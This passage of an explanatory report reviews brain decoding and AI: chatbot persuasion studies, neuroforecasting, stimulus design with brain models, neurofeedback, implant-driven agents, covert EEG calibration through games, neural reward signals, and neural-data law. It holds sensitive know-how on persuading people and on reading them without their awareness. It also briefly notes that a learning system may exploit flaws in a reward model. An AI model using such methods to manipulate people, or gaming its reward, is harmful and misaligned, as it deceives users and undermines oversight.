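How a model presents an argument may also matter less than the argument's content. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot presented the same arguments in different styles. Attitudes moved by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. Established theories of persuasion had led the researchers to expect a different result.

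Personalisation can also backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised donation appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. Suppose a correct guess about someone adds g to a message's effect, a wrong guess subtracts h, and a decoder is right with probability p. Using the decoder then beats sending everyone the generic message only if

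p > h / (g + h)

If a wrong guess does twice as much harm as a right guess does good, the decoder must be right more than two-thirds of the time to help on balance. Many of the belief and intention decoders tested so far would not reach that accuracy outside the laboratory.

These findings may change as researchers run more studies. Only one study reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly tested personalisation.

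### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

No large experiment has given a persuasive chatbot live brain data, but a small one has used other bodily signals. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against one of their opinions. In two of them, the model received the measurements and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. The participants learned about this only after the second conversation.

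Before they knew, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it did not. Over all four conversations, opinions shifted 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had the measurements, also on a seven-point scale. Opinions moved towards the chatbot in 53% of conversations with the measurements and 26% of those without. The researchers measured opinions straight after each conversation, so the shifts may not have lasted.

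The experiment lacks a control that would show whether the measurements mattered. When the researchers withheld the measurements, they also removed the instructions to adapt. The chatbot then asked more questions, with question marks in 92% of its replies instead of 68%, and participants may have found the version that asked fewer questions more convincing. Giving the chatbot the same instructions with another person's heart rate would separate the two explanations, much as feeding noise to a brain decoder serves as a control.

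### Predicting which messages will work

Brain data might help a campaigner choose a message even if it reveals little about the recipient. Researchers scan a small group of people while they look at advertisements or appeals, then test whether the group's brain activity predicts how a much larger audience responds. Some call this neuroforecasting.

In an early study, *Functional Brain Imaging Predicts Public Health Campaign Success*, researchers scanned 50 smokers while they looked at anti-smoking messages. The researchers used activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in thinking about oneself, to predict responses to 400,000 emails containing the same messages. This activity and the smokers' own ratings together accounted for up to 65% of the variation in responses between messages.

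The newest pooled analysis, *Brain activity explains message effectiveness* (2025) by Christin Scholz, Hang-Yee Chan and colleagues, found a much weaker relationship. It reanalysed the raw data from 16 fMRI studies, with 572 people and 739 messages about health, products, crowdfunding and other topics. Activity in areas linked to reward and to thinking about other people was associated with greater message effectiveness, both among the people scanned and in larger audiences. The brain data also added information about the larger audiences beyond what the scanned people reported.

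For those audiences, the researchers described the effect to Dolan (2026), in *Neuroimaging data reveals a “common currency” for effective communication*, as small, with a Cohen's d of 0.22. By the usual conversion, this corresponds to a correlation of

r = d / √(d² + 4) ≈ 0.11

which accounts for about 1% of the variation. If both measures follow bell curves, the message with the stronger brain response would be the more effective of two about 53% of the time. The average hides large differences between types of message, so brain data may be much more useful for some campaigns than for others.

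Stronger brain responses can also accompany less effective advertising. In *The Effectiveness of Online Messages for Promoting Smoking Cessation Resources*, banners that produced more brain activity typical of negative emotion and vivid imagery got fewer clicks. A campaigner who assumed that a stronger emotional response always means a better advertisement would have chosen the banners that got fewer clicks.

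Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, measured how much brain data adds to laboratory choices when predicting online popularity. They used earlier scans of people deciding which crowdfunding projects to support or which videos to watch, then recorded the choices of larger groups online. The last two columns show how much of the variation in online popularity each set of predictors accounts for.

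| Experiment | People scanned | People online | Laboratory choices alone | Choices and brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdfunding | 37 | 2,956 | 9.9% | 31.1% |
| Videos | 40 | 992 | 0.5% | 22.7% |

These are large gains, but the reported uncertainties imply that the team had only about 36 projects and 32 videos. With so few items, adding two random measurements instead of the two brain measurements would raise the score by five to seven points on average. *Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data* (the 2026 pitch study) has a similar problem. It reports a correlation of 0.66 between viewers' brain activity and the money raised, compared with 0.46 for the viewers' own predictions, but its significance values imply only 14 pitches, too few to show that EEG is the better predictor.

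Genevsky and colleagues think brain activity can outperform choices because some of it is more similar across people. In their model, the value U of option o to person i has two parts:

U_io = V_ao + V_io

Part of what drives a person's choices is shared by everyone, and part is personal. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a small area deep in the brain that responds to expected rewards, seems to track the shared part. It predicted online popularity even when the online group differed from the people scanned in age, income and other characteristics. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex helped predict the scanned people's own choices but not the online group's.

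The method therefore works best for what people have in common, so it can help choose one message for a large audience but not tailor messages to individuals. A campaigner also would not need brain data from the people they wanted to influence, since 20 to 25 paid volunteers seemed to be enough in these experiments.

Neuroforecasting has predicted clicks, donations and views, but has not changed them. Scholz and colleagues say the next step is to design messages that activate the brain areas used for these predictions and test whether those messages work better.

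### Testing messages on a simulated brain

Encoding models could make such tests much cheaper, because they predict brain activity without scanning anyone. The most ambitious is TRIBE v2, described in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) and trained on more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people. It combines embeddings of video, sound and text from existing AI models to predict activity at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain. It can do this for new stimuli and new people, several times more accurately than traditional linear models.

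It also reproduced well-known results, such as which areas respond most to faces, places and words. But *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) notes that the original tests left out some of the best-established features of the sensory brain, including how visual areas map positions in the field of view. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) adds that because the model learned from fMRI, it cannot predict changes too fast for fMRI to record.

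Other models cover narrower tasks. *RABBiT* (2026) predicts a new person's fMRI responses to speech using few or no scans of that person. *Concept2Brain* generates artificial EEG responses to the meaning and emotional content of pictures or text, and anyone can use it as a web service.

High accuracy scores for these models can be misleading, because much of the brain's response is the same whatever a person sees. *SENSA* (2026), a model that predicts responses to images, reached a correlation of 0.84 with real fMRI recordings from the Natural Scenes Dataset. The correlation fell to 0.35 after the researchers removed the activity common to all the images. With the same correction, it was about 0.21 for EEG and 0.20 for MEG. Noise in the recordings keeps even a perfect model below 1, but the corrected figures are a better guide to how well a simulated brain could rank two similar messages.

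Experiments have shown that models of the brain can help researchers choose stimuli that change brain activity in predictable ways. In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a model of the visual system to create images that controlled the activity of neurons in monkeys. Gu, Jamison and colleagues later used selected and artificial images to change human fMRI responses predictably. Tuckute and colleagues (2024) fitted an encoding model to people's responses to 1,000 sentences, then used it to find new sentences predicted to produce unusually strong or weak activity in the brain's language areas. The sentences had the predicted effect in people whose data had not been used to fit the model.

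These experiments changed brain responses, which is not the same as changing beliefs. Tuckute and colleagues found that language areas responded strongly to surprising sentences, and a sentence can be surprising without convincing anyone.

A system can also adjust its images as it goes along. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MindPilot*, search for the image u that brings a person's EEG closest to a target:

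u* = argmax_u sim(f(g(u)), y_target)

Here g(u) is the EEG response to the image, f extracts its main features, and y_target holds the features the system is meant to produce. Most of the tests used a simulated brain for g, and in these the similarity to the target rose from 0.60 for random images to 0.85 for the best.

The team then tested the system with ten people, each of whom memorised a picture. The system used their EEG to guide which images it showed them, and over ten rounds they rated the images as increasingly similar to the memorised picture. The researchers also checked whether the EEG scores matched the ratings, but the recordings from four of the ten people were too poor to use for this.

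In a separate test, the system searched for images that made people feel happier. Average ratings rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 (sad) to 1 (happy). This result comes closest to influencing someone's feelings, but the system relied on the person's own rating after each image, not on EEG. The ratings describe the response to each image as it appeared, so they do not show a lasting change in mood.

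### Rewarding a pattern of brain activity

Decoded neurofeedback tries to change brain activity more directly. Researchers first train a decoder to recognise a target pattern, such as the activity that accompanies liking a face. A person in an fMRI scanner then tries to make a disc on a screen grow, knowing only that a bigger disc earns a bigger reward. The disc grows when the person's brain activity resembles the target, so over several sessions people learn to produce the pattern, usually without knowing what it represents.

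In 2011, Shibata and colleagues in Kyoto and Boston used this method to improve people's ability to recognise a particular visual pattern without showing it to them during training. In 2016, Shibata and colleagues applied it to preferences. While volunteers looked at neutral faces, the researchers rewarded one group for brain activity associated with liking a face and another for activity associated with disliking one. Each group's ratings of those faces then moved in the intended direction. The faces were unfamiliar, so the volunteers had little reason to feel strongly about them.

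The evidence on fear is more mixed. Koizumi and colleagues (2016) used mild electric shocks to make 17 people afraid of two coloured patterns, then rewarded them for producing the brain activity associated with one of the patterns. They later sweated less in response to that pattern than to the other. Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues (2018) tested the method on common fears, such as fear of spiders or snakes. They built the decoders from other people's brain responses, so calibration did not require the volunteers to look at the animals they feared. The volunteers sweated less and showed less activity in the amygdala, an area involved in detecting threats, but they did not report feeling less afraid.

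A double-blind trial by Cushing and colleagues (2024) partly replicated this in people with diagnosed phobias. Amygdala responses fell for the targeted animal but not for another animal the person feared. The main result came from 18 of the 23 people randomised, and the research team overlapped with the original one, so larger tests by independent teams would be more convincing.

At least one effect of decoded neurofeedback has lasted for months. Amano and colleagues (2016) trained volunteers to associate vertical stripes with the colour red, and the volunteers were still more likely to see grey vertical stripes as reddish three to five months later. It is less clear how long changes in preferences and fear last.

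None of these studies tried to change a political opinion or a factual belief. The training takes hours in a scanner, usually over several days, and participants have to work for the reward. But they can cooperate fully without knowing which response they are strengthening, so their consent to the training doesn't mean they have agreed to the change.

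## What an AI system would need to use brain decoding

In all the experiments on influencing people, a research team recruited the volunteers, ran the equipment and fitted the decoder. An AI system could use brain decoding as a tool only if someone did this work for it and the results arrived in time to affect what the system did next.

### From a sensor to an action

| Requirement | What exists | What is missing | What could supply it |
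|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor on the person | Implants in trial participants, hospital scanners, consumer EEG headsets | A wearable device that records enough detail for sentences | Wearable MEG outside shielded rooms, safer implants |
| A live data feed | Continuous streams from implants and headsets, and from some research scanners | Access for outside software | Manufacturers and users who agree to share the feed |
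| Calibration | About 30 minutes of attempted speech, or an hour of fMRI | Accurate decoding without the person's help | Recordings from many more people and devices |
| A decoder for the content wanted | Attempted speech, typing, seen pictures | Free inner speech, plans for next month, standing beliefs | Recordings with reliable labels for that content |
| Enough speed and accuracy | Text within seconds from implants, with over 99% of words right in the best tests | Live sentences from outside the skull | Better sensors and more data |
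| A way to check the result | Corrections by the user | A check on thoughts the person does not confirm | Cooperation, or later behaviour that reveals the answer |

Sending brain recordings to an AI system live is mostly an engineering task, even for fMRI. In *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI*, the scanner produced a new brain image every 1.5 seconds, and open-source software streamed it to a cloud platform for analysis.

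Decoded sentences are hard to check because a decoder can produce a fluent sentence from a poor recording. An AI system would need both the sentence and an estimate of how well it fits the recording.

### An implant user with an AI assistant

In October 2026, Neuralink engineers spent three days at the home of Kenneth, a trial participant who has had ALS for seven years, and built new features for his implant. One lets him start an AI agent by silently saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task. 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the agent, which runs on the AI model Grok, took control of his computer and opened YouTube.

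Гоменюк (2026), in *В нейроинтерфейс Neuralink встроили чат-бот Grok*, reports that the engineers built software to detect when the user is trying to speak, so the user doesn't have to press a button before and after each message. The implant may therefore be picking up attempted speech rather than purely inner speech.

An agent makes the implant more useful without adding electrodes. Controlling a cursor can take dozens of small commands, and the user has to watch each one. With an agent, as 凤凰网 points out, the user gives one sentence and the software works out the steps.

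Decoding mistakes grow when an AI agent acts on them. A listener who hears a wrong word can ask what the speaker meant, but an agent may take ten steps before the user notices. The decoder got only about half of Casey Harrell's everyday sentences right the first time, though many of the rest were close enough for a person to understand. Even a small error can mislead an agent. If the decoder turns "send it to Jan" into "send it to Dan," the agent may send it to the wrong person.

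Asking the user to confirm every command would be safe but slow. A simple rule is to ask when

(1 − p) × L > c

where p is the probability that the decoded command is right, L is the time it would take to undo a wrong action, and c is the time it takes to confirm. Suppose p is 90% and confirming takes five seconds. Opening the wrong video costs perhaps 20 seconds, so the expected loss is two seconds and the agent should go ahead. An email to the wrong person might take an hour to put right, an expected loss of six minutes, so the agent should ask. The rule works only if p is accurate, and some actions cannot be undone at all.

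Accidental activation also matters more. Nobody has measured how often a keyword lock like the one Kunz and colleagues tested would open by accident in daily life. Harrell produced 183,000 sentences at home. If one in every 10,000 had started an agent by mistake, it would have happened about 18 times.

The assistant can also change what the user seems to say. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* describes another Neuralink user, Brad Smith, who uses Grok to help write his replies. In one, he wrote that he was "typing this straight from my brain", but the reply contained several em dashes, which chatbots often use. The dashes are weak evidence about who wrote any particular phrase, but readers usually have no better evidence. Smith may be happy with the arrangement because he can reply much faster. A record of which words he selected and which the model added would let others tell them apart.

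Every component that a user like Kenneth would need now exists, at least as a prototype, but there is still no evidence that an agent does the right thing over months of ordinary use. Yang and colleagues conclude that sustained communication depends on manageable calibration, feedback and user control as well as accuracy.

The assistant needs only the decoded words to do its job, so it can work without access to the raw recordings.

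### A person whose beliefs someone else wants

Suppose the police want an AI system to find out whether a detainee supports a banned party. They would have trouble getting a usable brain recording. All the devices that record brain activity well enough to decode detailed content have to be in, on or around the head. An implant requires surgery, and a detainee can spoil an fMRI scan by moving slightly. Guards could force an EEG cap onto the detainee's head, but the detainee could fill the recording with muscle activity by clenching their jaw.

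The data feed would work if the detainee kept still, but the most accurate decoders also need the person to follow instructions during calibration. Zero-shot image decoders don't require this step, but they would not help in this case.

There is also no decoder for standing beliefs. The police could show statements to the detainee and try to classify the reactions, as Douglas and colleagues did with volunteers, but that method needs honest answers to label the recordings. The detainee could lie during calibration or do mental arithmetic during the test.

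Finally, the police could check the decoder's answer only against independent evidence of what the detainee believed, and if they had that, they would hardly need the decoder. Without such evidence, they could not tell a correct result from the many false alarms that a search for a rare belief produces.

An AI system can meet more of the requirements for decoding when the person is unaware of it. For example, someone who plays a game with a consumer EEG headset has agreed to wear the device, and the sensor and data feed are already in place. The game also controls what appears on the screen and when, so hours of ordinary play could provide labelled recordings for calibration without the player noticing.

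In this case, the limit is what the decoder can detect. A game could perhaps test whether a player recognizes a face or logo by spreading the several hundred presentations that EEG needs over many sessions. But recognition would not show what the player thinks of the person or company, and the player's online posts would usually be a better source for that.

### Brain signals as feedback for a learning system

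Brain signals could also help people teach AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and learns from a numerical reward. People can supply the reward by rating what the system does, but this is slow. When someone sees an unexpected mistake, EEG can record a brief change in voltage called an error-related potential. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) explains that this response is automatic, so the person does not have to stop and rate anything.

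*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) tests this on a robot-arm task. A decoder estimates from EEG the probability that an observer would see the current action as a mistake, and the system converts this into a second reward. In simplified form,

reward = task reward + α × brain feedback

where α sets how much the brain feedback counts. A path efficiency of 1 would presumably be the most direct route.

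| Weight of brain feedback (α) | Success rate | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 0.73 |

Giving the EEG decoder's output a moderate weight seems to help, but too much weight seems to hurt, perhaps because the decoder's errors then outweigh the task reward. But the results had a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points. If the runs were independent, an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from 22% to 37% would require about 120 runs at each setting. Picking the best of five weights after seeing the results also probably exaggerates the gain.

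Earlier systems often reduced the signal to a yes-or-no error alarm and needed calibration for each user. If mistakes are rare, most alarms can be false, as with tests for rare beliefs. Using the probability of an error instead of an alarm keeps more of the information but doesn't remove the noise.

*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) raises two more objections. Many systems need live EEG whenever they run, and the signal arrives only after the mistake, which is too late for a car. The paper instead trains a model to predict the EEG response from an image of the road and uses the prediction as part of the reward, so the car no longer needs a passenger in an EEG cap. However, that part of the reward now comes from a model of how people react, and a learning system may find situations in which the model is wrong.

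*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) explores near-infrared recordings as an alternative to EEG, partly because EEG signals are brief and prone to artefacts. Near-infrared recordings measure a slower blood response, which might suit judgements about a whole attempt better than judgements about a single movement.

Even with better sensors, all these methods would detect only the mistakes a person notices. It is easy to see that a robot arm has dropped a cup, but a subtle flaw in a long piece of code may produce no brain response at all. Error signals are therefore least useful for the tasks where people most need help supervising an AI system.

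### Tuning models on brain recordings

Researchers can also train an AI model to match brain activity directly. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reviews this idea and several others. Ordinary training data shows what people decided, while a brain recording might also contain information about how they decided. This could matter most for judgements that people find hard to explain, such as whether to trust someone or how to avoid a crash.

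The best early result came from three families of speech models that Moussa and colleagues fine-tuned on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. The tuned models predicted activity in meaning-related brain areas better, relied less on low-level features of the sound and improved on tasks such as speech recognition. But another team found no benefit from fine-tuning language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions. Mineault and colleagues suggest there may have been too little data, and they found no clear demonstration of fine-tuning on brain data that was directly relevant to AI safety.

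Brain data also has to compete with simply asking people. Mineault and colleagues compare the two by the information they provide per second. Speech carries about 39 bits a second, and many other kinds of behaviour at most about 10. The published brain-decoding rates they collected include:

| Recording and task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Implant, speech | 8.7–13.3 |
| Implant, handwriting | 6.6 |
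| fMRI, text | 7.0 |
| EEG, free spelling | 1.3 |
| Ultrasound, intended movement | 0.09 |
| Near-infrared light, three-way choice | 0.08 |

The fMRI figure looks like an overestimate. The Princeton decoder provided about 0.3 bits a second in its fastest live setting and 0.9 offline, though its task was different. Even the best implants provide information more slowly than ordinary speech, and at far greater cost. Recording brains therefore makes sense mainly when behaviour cannot provide the information.

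Mineault and colleagues recommend recording a few people for tens or hundreds of hours. One project they describe scanned people while they watched about 50 hours of the television series *Friends*. Much larger collections of recordings have since become available, including the one used to train TRIBE v2. This weakens the explanation that researchers lack data, at least for films and speech. Recordings of people making difficult moral decisions are still scarce.

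### Learning human values from neural data

A more ambitious proposal is to use neuroscience to work out what people value. In inverse reinforcement learning, an AI system observes someone's behaviour and infers the goals that would explain it. Many goals usually fit the same behaviour. For example, a person who walks past a restaurant might dislike the food, want to save money or have just eaten.

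*AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017) proposes using knowledge of the brain to narrow down what people might value. It divides human values into drives shared with other mammals, the results of human thought, and several thousand years of culture. An AI system could start from this outline and refine it by observing people, which might take fewer risky trials than starting from nothing. The paper acknowledges major controversies in the fields that would have to supply the outline.

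Recordings from the brain's reward system might provide more direct evidence. Some neurons that release dopamine respond to the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. The standard model of this signal is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward at this moment, V(s) is the total future reward the animal expected before the event, and V(s′) is what it expects afterwards. The factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and δ is the surprise that the neurons signal. Rearranging gives the reward:

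r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′)

A researcher could calculate r from δ and the expectations, but nobody records the expectations directly, and different combinations of rewards and expectations can produce the same δ. The neurons also sit deep in the brain, where scalp sensors pick up little and fMRI gives only a slow average over many cells.

The approach can work for something learned, as it does in songbirds. A young bird memorises its tutor's song, and its dopamine neurons fire more when its own singing sounds better than expected and less when it sounds worse. Researchers could interpret this signal because they knew what the bird was trying to sing, but there is no equivalent reference recording for human values.

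Another method is to train AI models with different goals and see which one best predicts brain activity. Mineault and colleagues found that scores on a public benchmark of this kind had been flat for about six years across nine datasets of visual responses. They also cite a study in which a model trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted brain responses to podcasts equally well. A close match to brain activity therefore does not show which goal the brain is pursuing.

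Even a correct reward function might be the wrong thing to copy, because human rewards change with hunger, age and company, and people often regret what they found rewarding. Mineault and colleagues propose selecting helpful drives, such as those behind cooperation, and leaving out aggression and the pursuit of power. That is sensible, but people would still have to decide which drives to include, because neural data cannot settle that question.

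The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that human motives ultimately come from relatively simple, inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He suggests working out how the circuits behind social and moral instincts operate. This would require a map of those circuits rather than a decoder for each person's thoughts, so progress in brain decoding would help only indirectly.

### What faster AI progress could change

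Better AI could improve several parts of brain decoding without new hardware. Decoders may miss much of the information in existing recordings. Fixing two bugs in the Oxford group's code noticeably improved word decoding on the same data, and AI agents have found improvements to Brain2Qwerty v2. Agents could also do the tedious work of converting hundreds of datasets into a common format, which would help decoders work on new people.

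There is a limit to what any of this can achieve. If M is the mental content, R the recording and D the decoder's output, then

I(M; D) ≤ I(M; R)

where I is the amount of information that one provides about the other. Processing a recording can preserve the information in it or lose some, but cannot add any. A decoder could make better guesses by also using the person's emails, but the improvement would come from the emails. Nobody knows how close today's decoders are to the limit, so a poor score does not prove that a recording is uninformative.

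A decoder can recover less from devices with slow or blurred signals, and it can recover nothing about a belief that left no trace in the recording.

Access to people's brains will probably change more slowly than software. Even if Brain2Qwerty's trend continued, people would have to spend another 270 hours in a MEG machine to reduce its character error rate to about 2%. Implants also require surgery, which further limits their use. In September 2025, companies were testing them only in people with severe medical conditions, and Neuralink hoped to implant one in a healthy person by 2030, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant* (2025).

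AI might help engineers design better sensors, which would raise the limit. Someone would still have to manufacture them, test their safety and persuade people to use them. To decode beliefs, researchers would also need trustworthy labels, which neither more computing power nor better sensors would provide.

### Who holds neural data, and what the law covers

University laboratories made most of the recordings used to build today's image and language decoders, and several of the largest collections are public. Hospitals and implant companies hold recordings from patients, and headset companies can collect them from customers. Different rules apply to each type of holder.

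The United States has no comprehensive federal law on neural data. The health privacy law HIPAA covers recordings made in medical settings but not most data from consumer devices, according to Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which gives narrower protection.

States have started to regulate neural data. Colorado and California passed laws in 2024, Connecticut and Montana in 2025, and Vermont in 2026, as Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026) reports. In September 2026, Delaware became the sixth state to pass one. Most of these laws extend consumer privacy rules to neural data, so they mainly restrict businesses rather than the police.

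Delaware's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is among the strictest. According to WilmerHale's *Delaware Adds New Requirements for Sensitive Data, Third-Party Contracts* (2026), a company will need a person's consent to process their neural data, and the processing must be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to a purpose the company has disclosed. The company may sell the data only if the sale is strictly necessary for a product or service the person asked for, and only if the person consents after being told who will receive the data. In California, by contrast, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a ban on selling sensitive data as "a step too far".

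The laws also differ in what they protect. Connecticut's definition covers information from measuring the central nervous system (Spivack and Victory, 2025, *Neural Data State Tracker Chart*), so it seems to exclude data from a wristband that detects nerve signals in the arm. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* notes that some proposals include information inferred from behaviour, while others exclude it. Under a law that excludes it, a company could need consent to infer someone's mood from EEG but not from typing speed.

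Enforcement varies too. According to Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026), some bills introduced in Illinois and Vermont that year would let individuals sue, which would make violations riskier for companies.

Sean Pauzauskie of the Neurorights Foundation says in Route Fifty's *States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices* (2025) that the early state laws were meant to protect the data itself, not to regulate the algorithms that use it. This leaves a problem raised in the same article by Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's law, that a company might learn far more from a stored recording in five years than it can today. Rules that tie each use to a specific purpose help, but deleting unneeded recordings would help more.

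Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The Act's preamble mentions brain-machine interfaces as one technology that could make such manipulation easier. An assistant that used brain data to choose a clearer explanation would not break this rule, but one that secretly used it to exploit a user's fear and empty their bank account probably would.

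The Act also bans AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer could therefore have grounds to monitor a driver's fatigue but not an office worker's enthusiasm. The ban does not cover shops or political campaigns. A separate rule bans using biometric data to sort individuals by traits such as political opinions or religious beliefs. This rule would probably cover a decoder that did so from brain recordings, since the Act's definition of biometric data includes physiological characteristics. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, including those of some organisations most likely to want to know an unwilling person's beliefs.

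The broadest international text is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2025. It calls for protecting neural data and other bodily data that can reveal mental states, and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity. The recommendation is not binding, so people cannot enforce it in court if their government ignores it.
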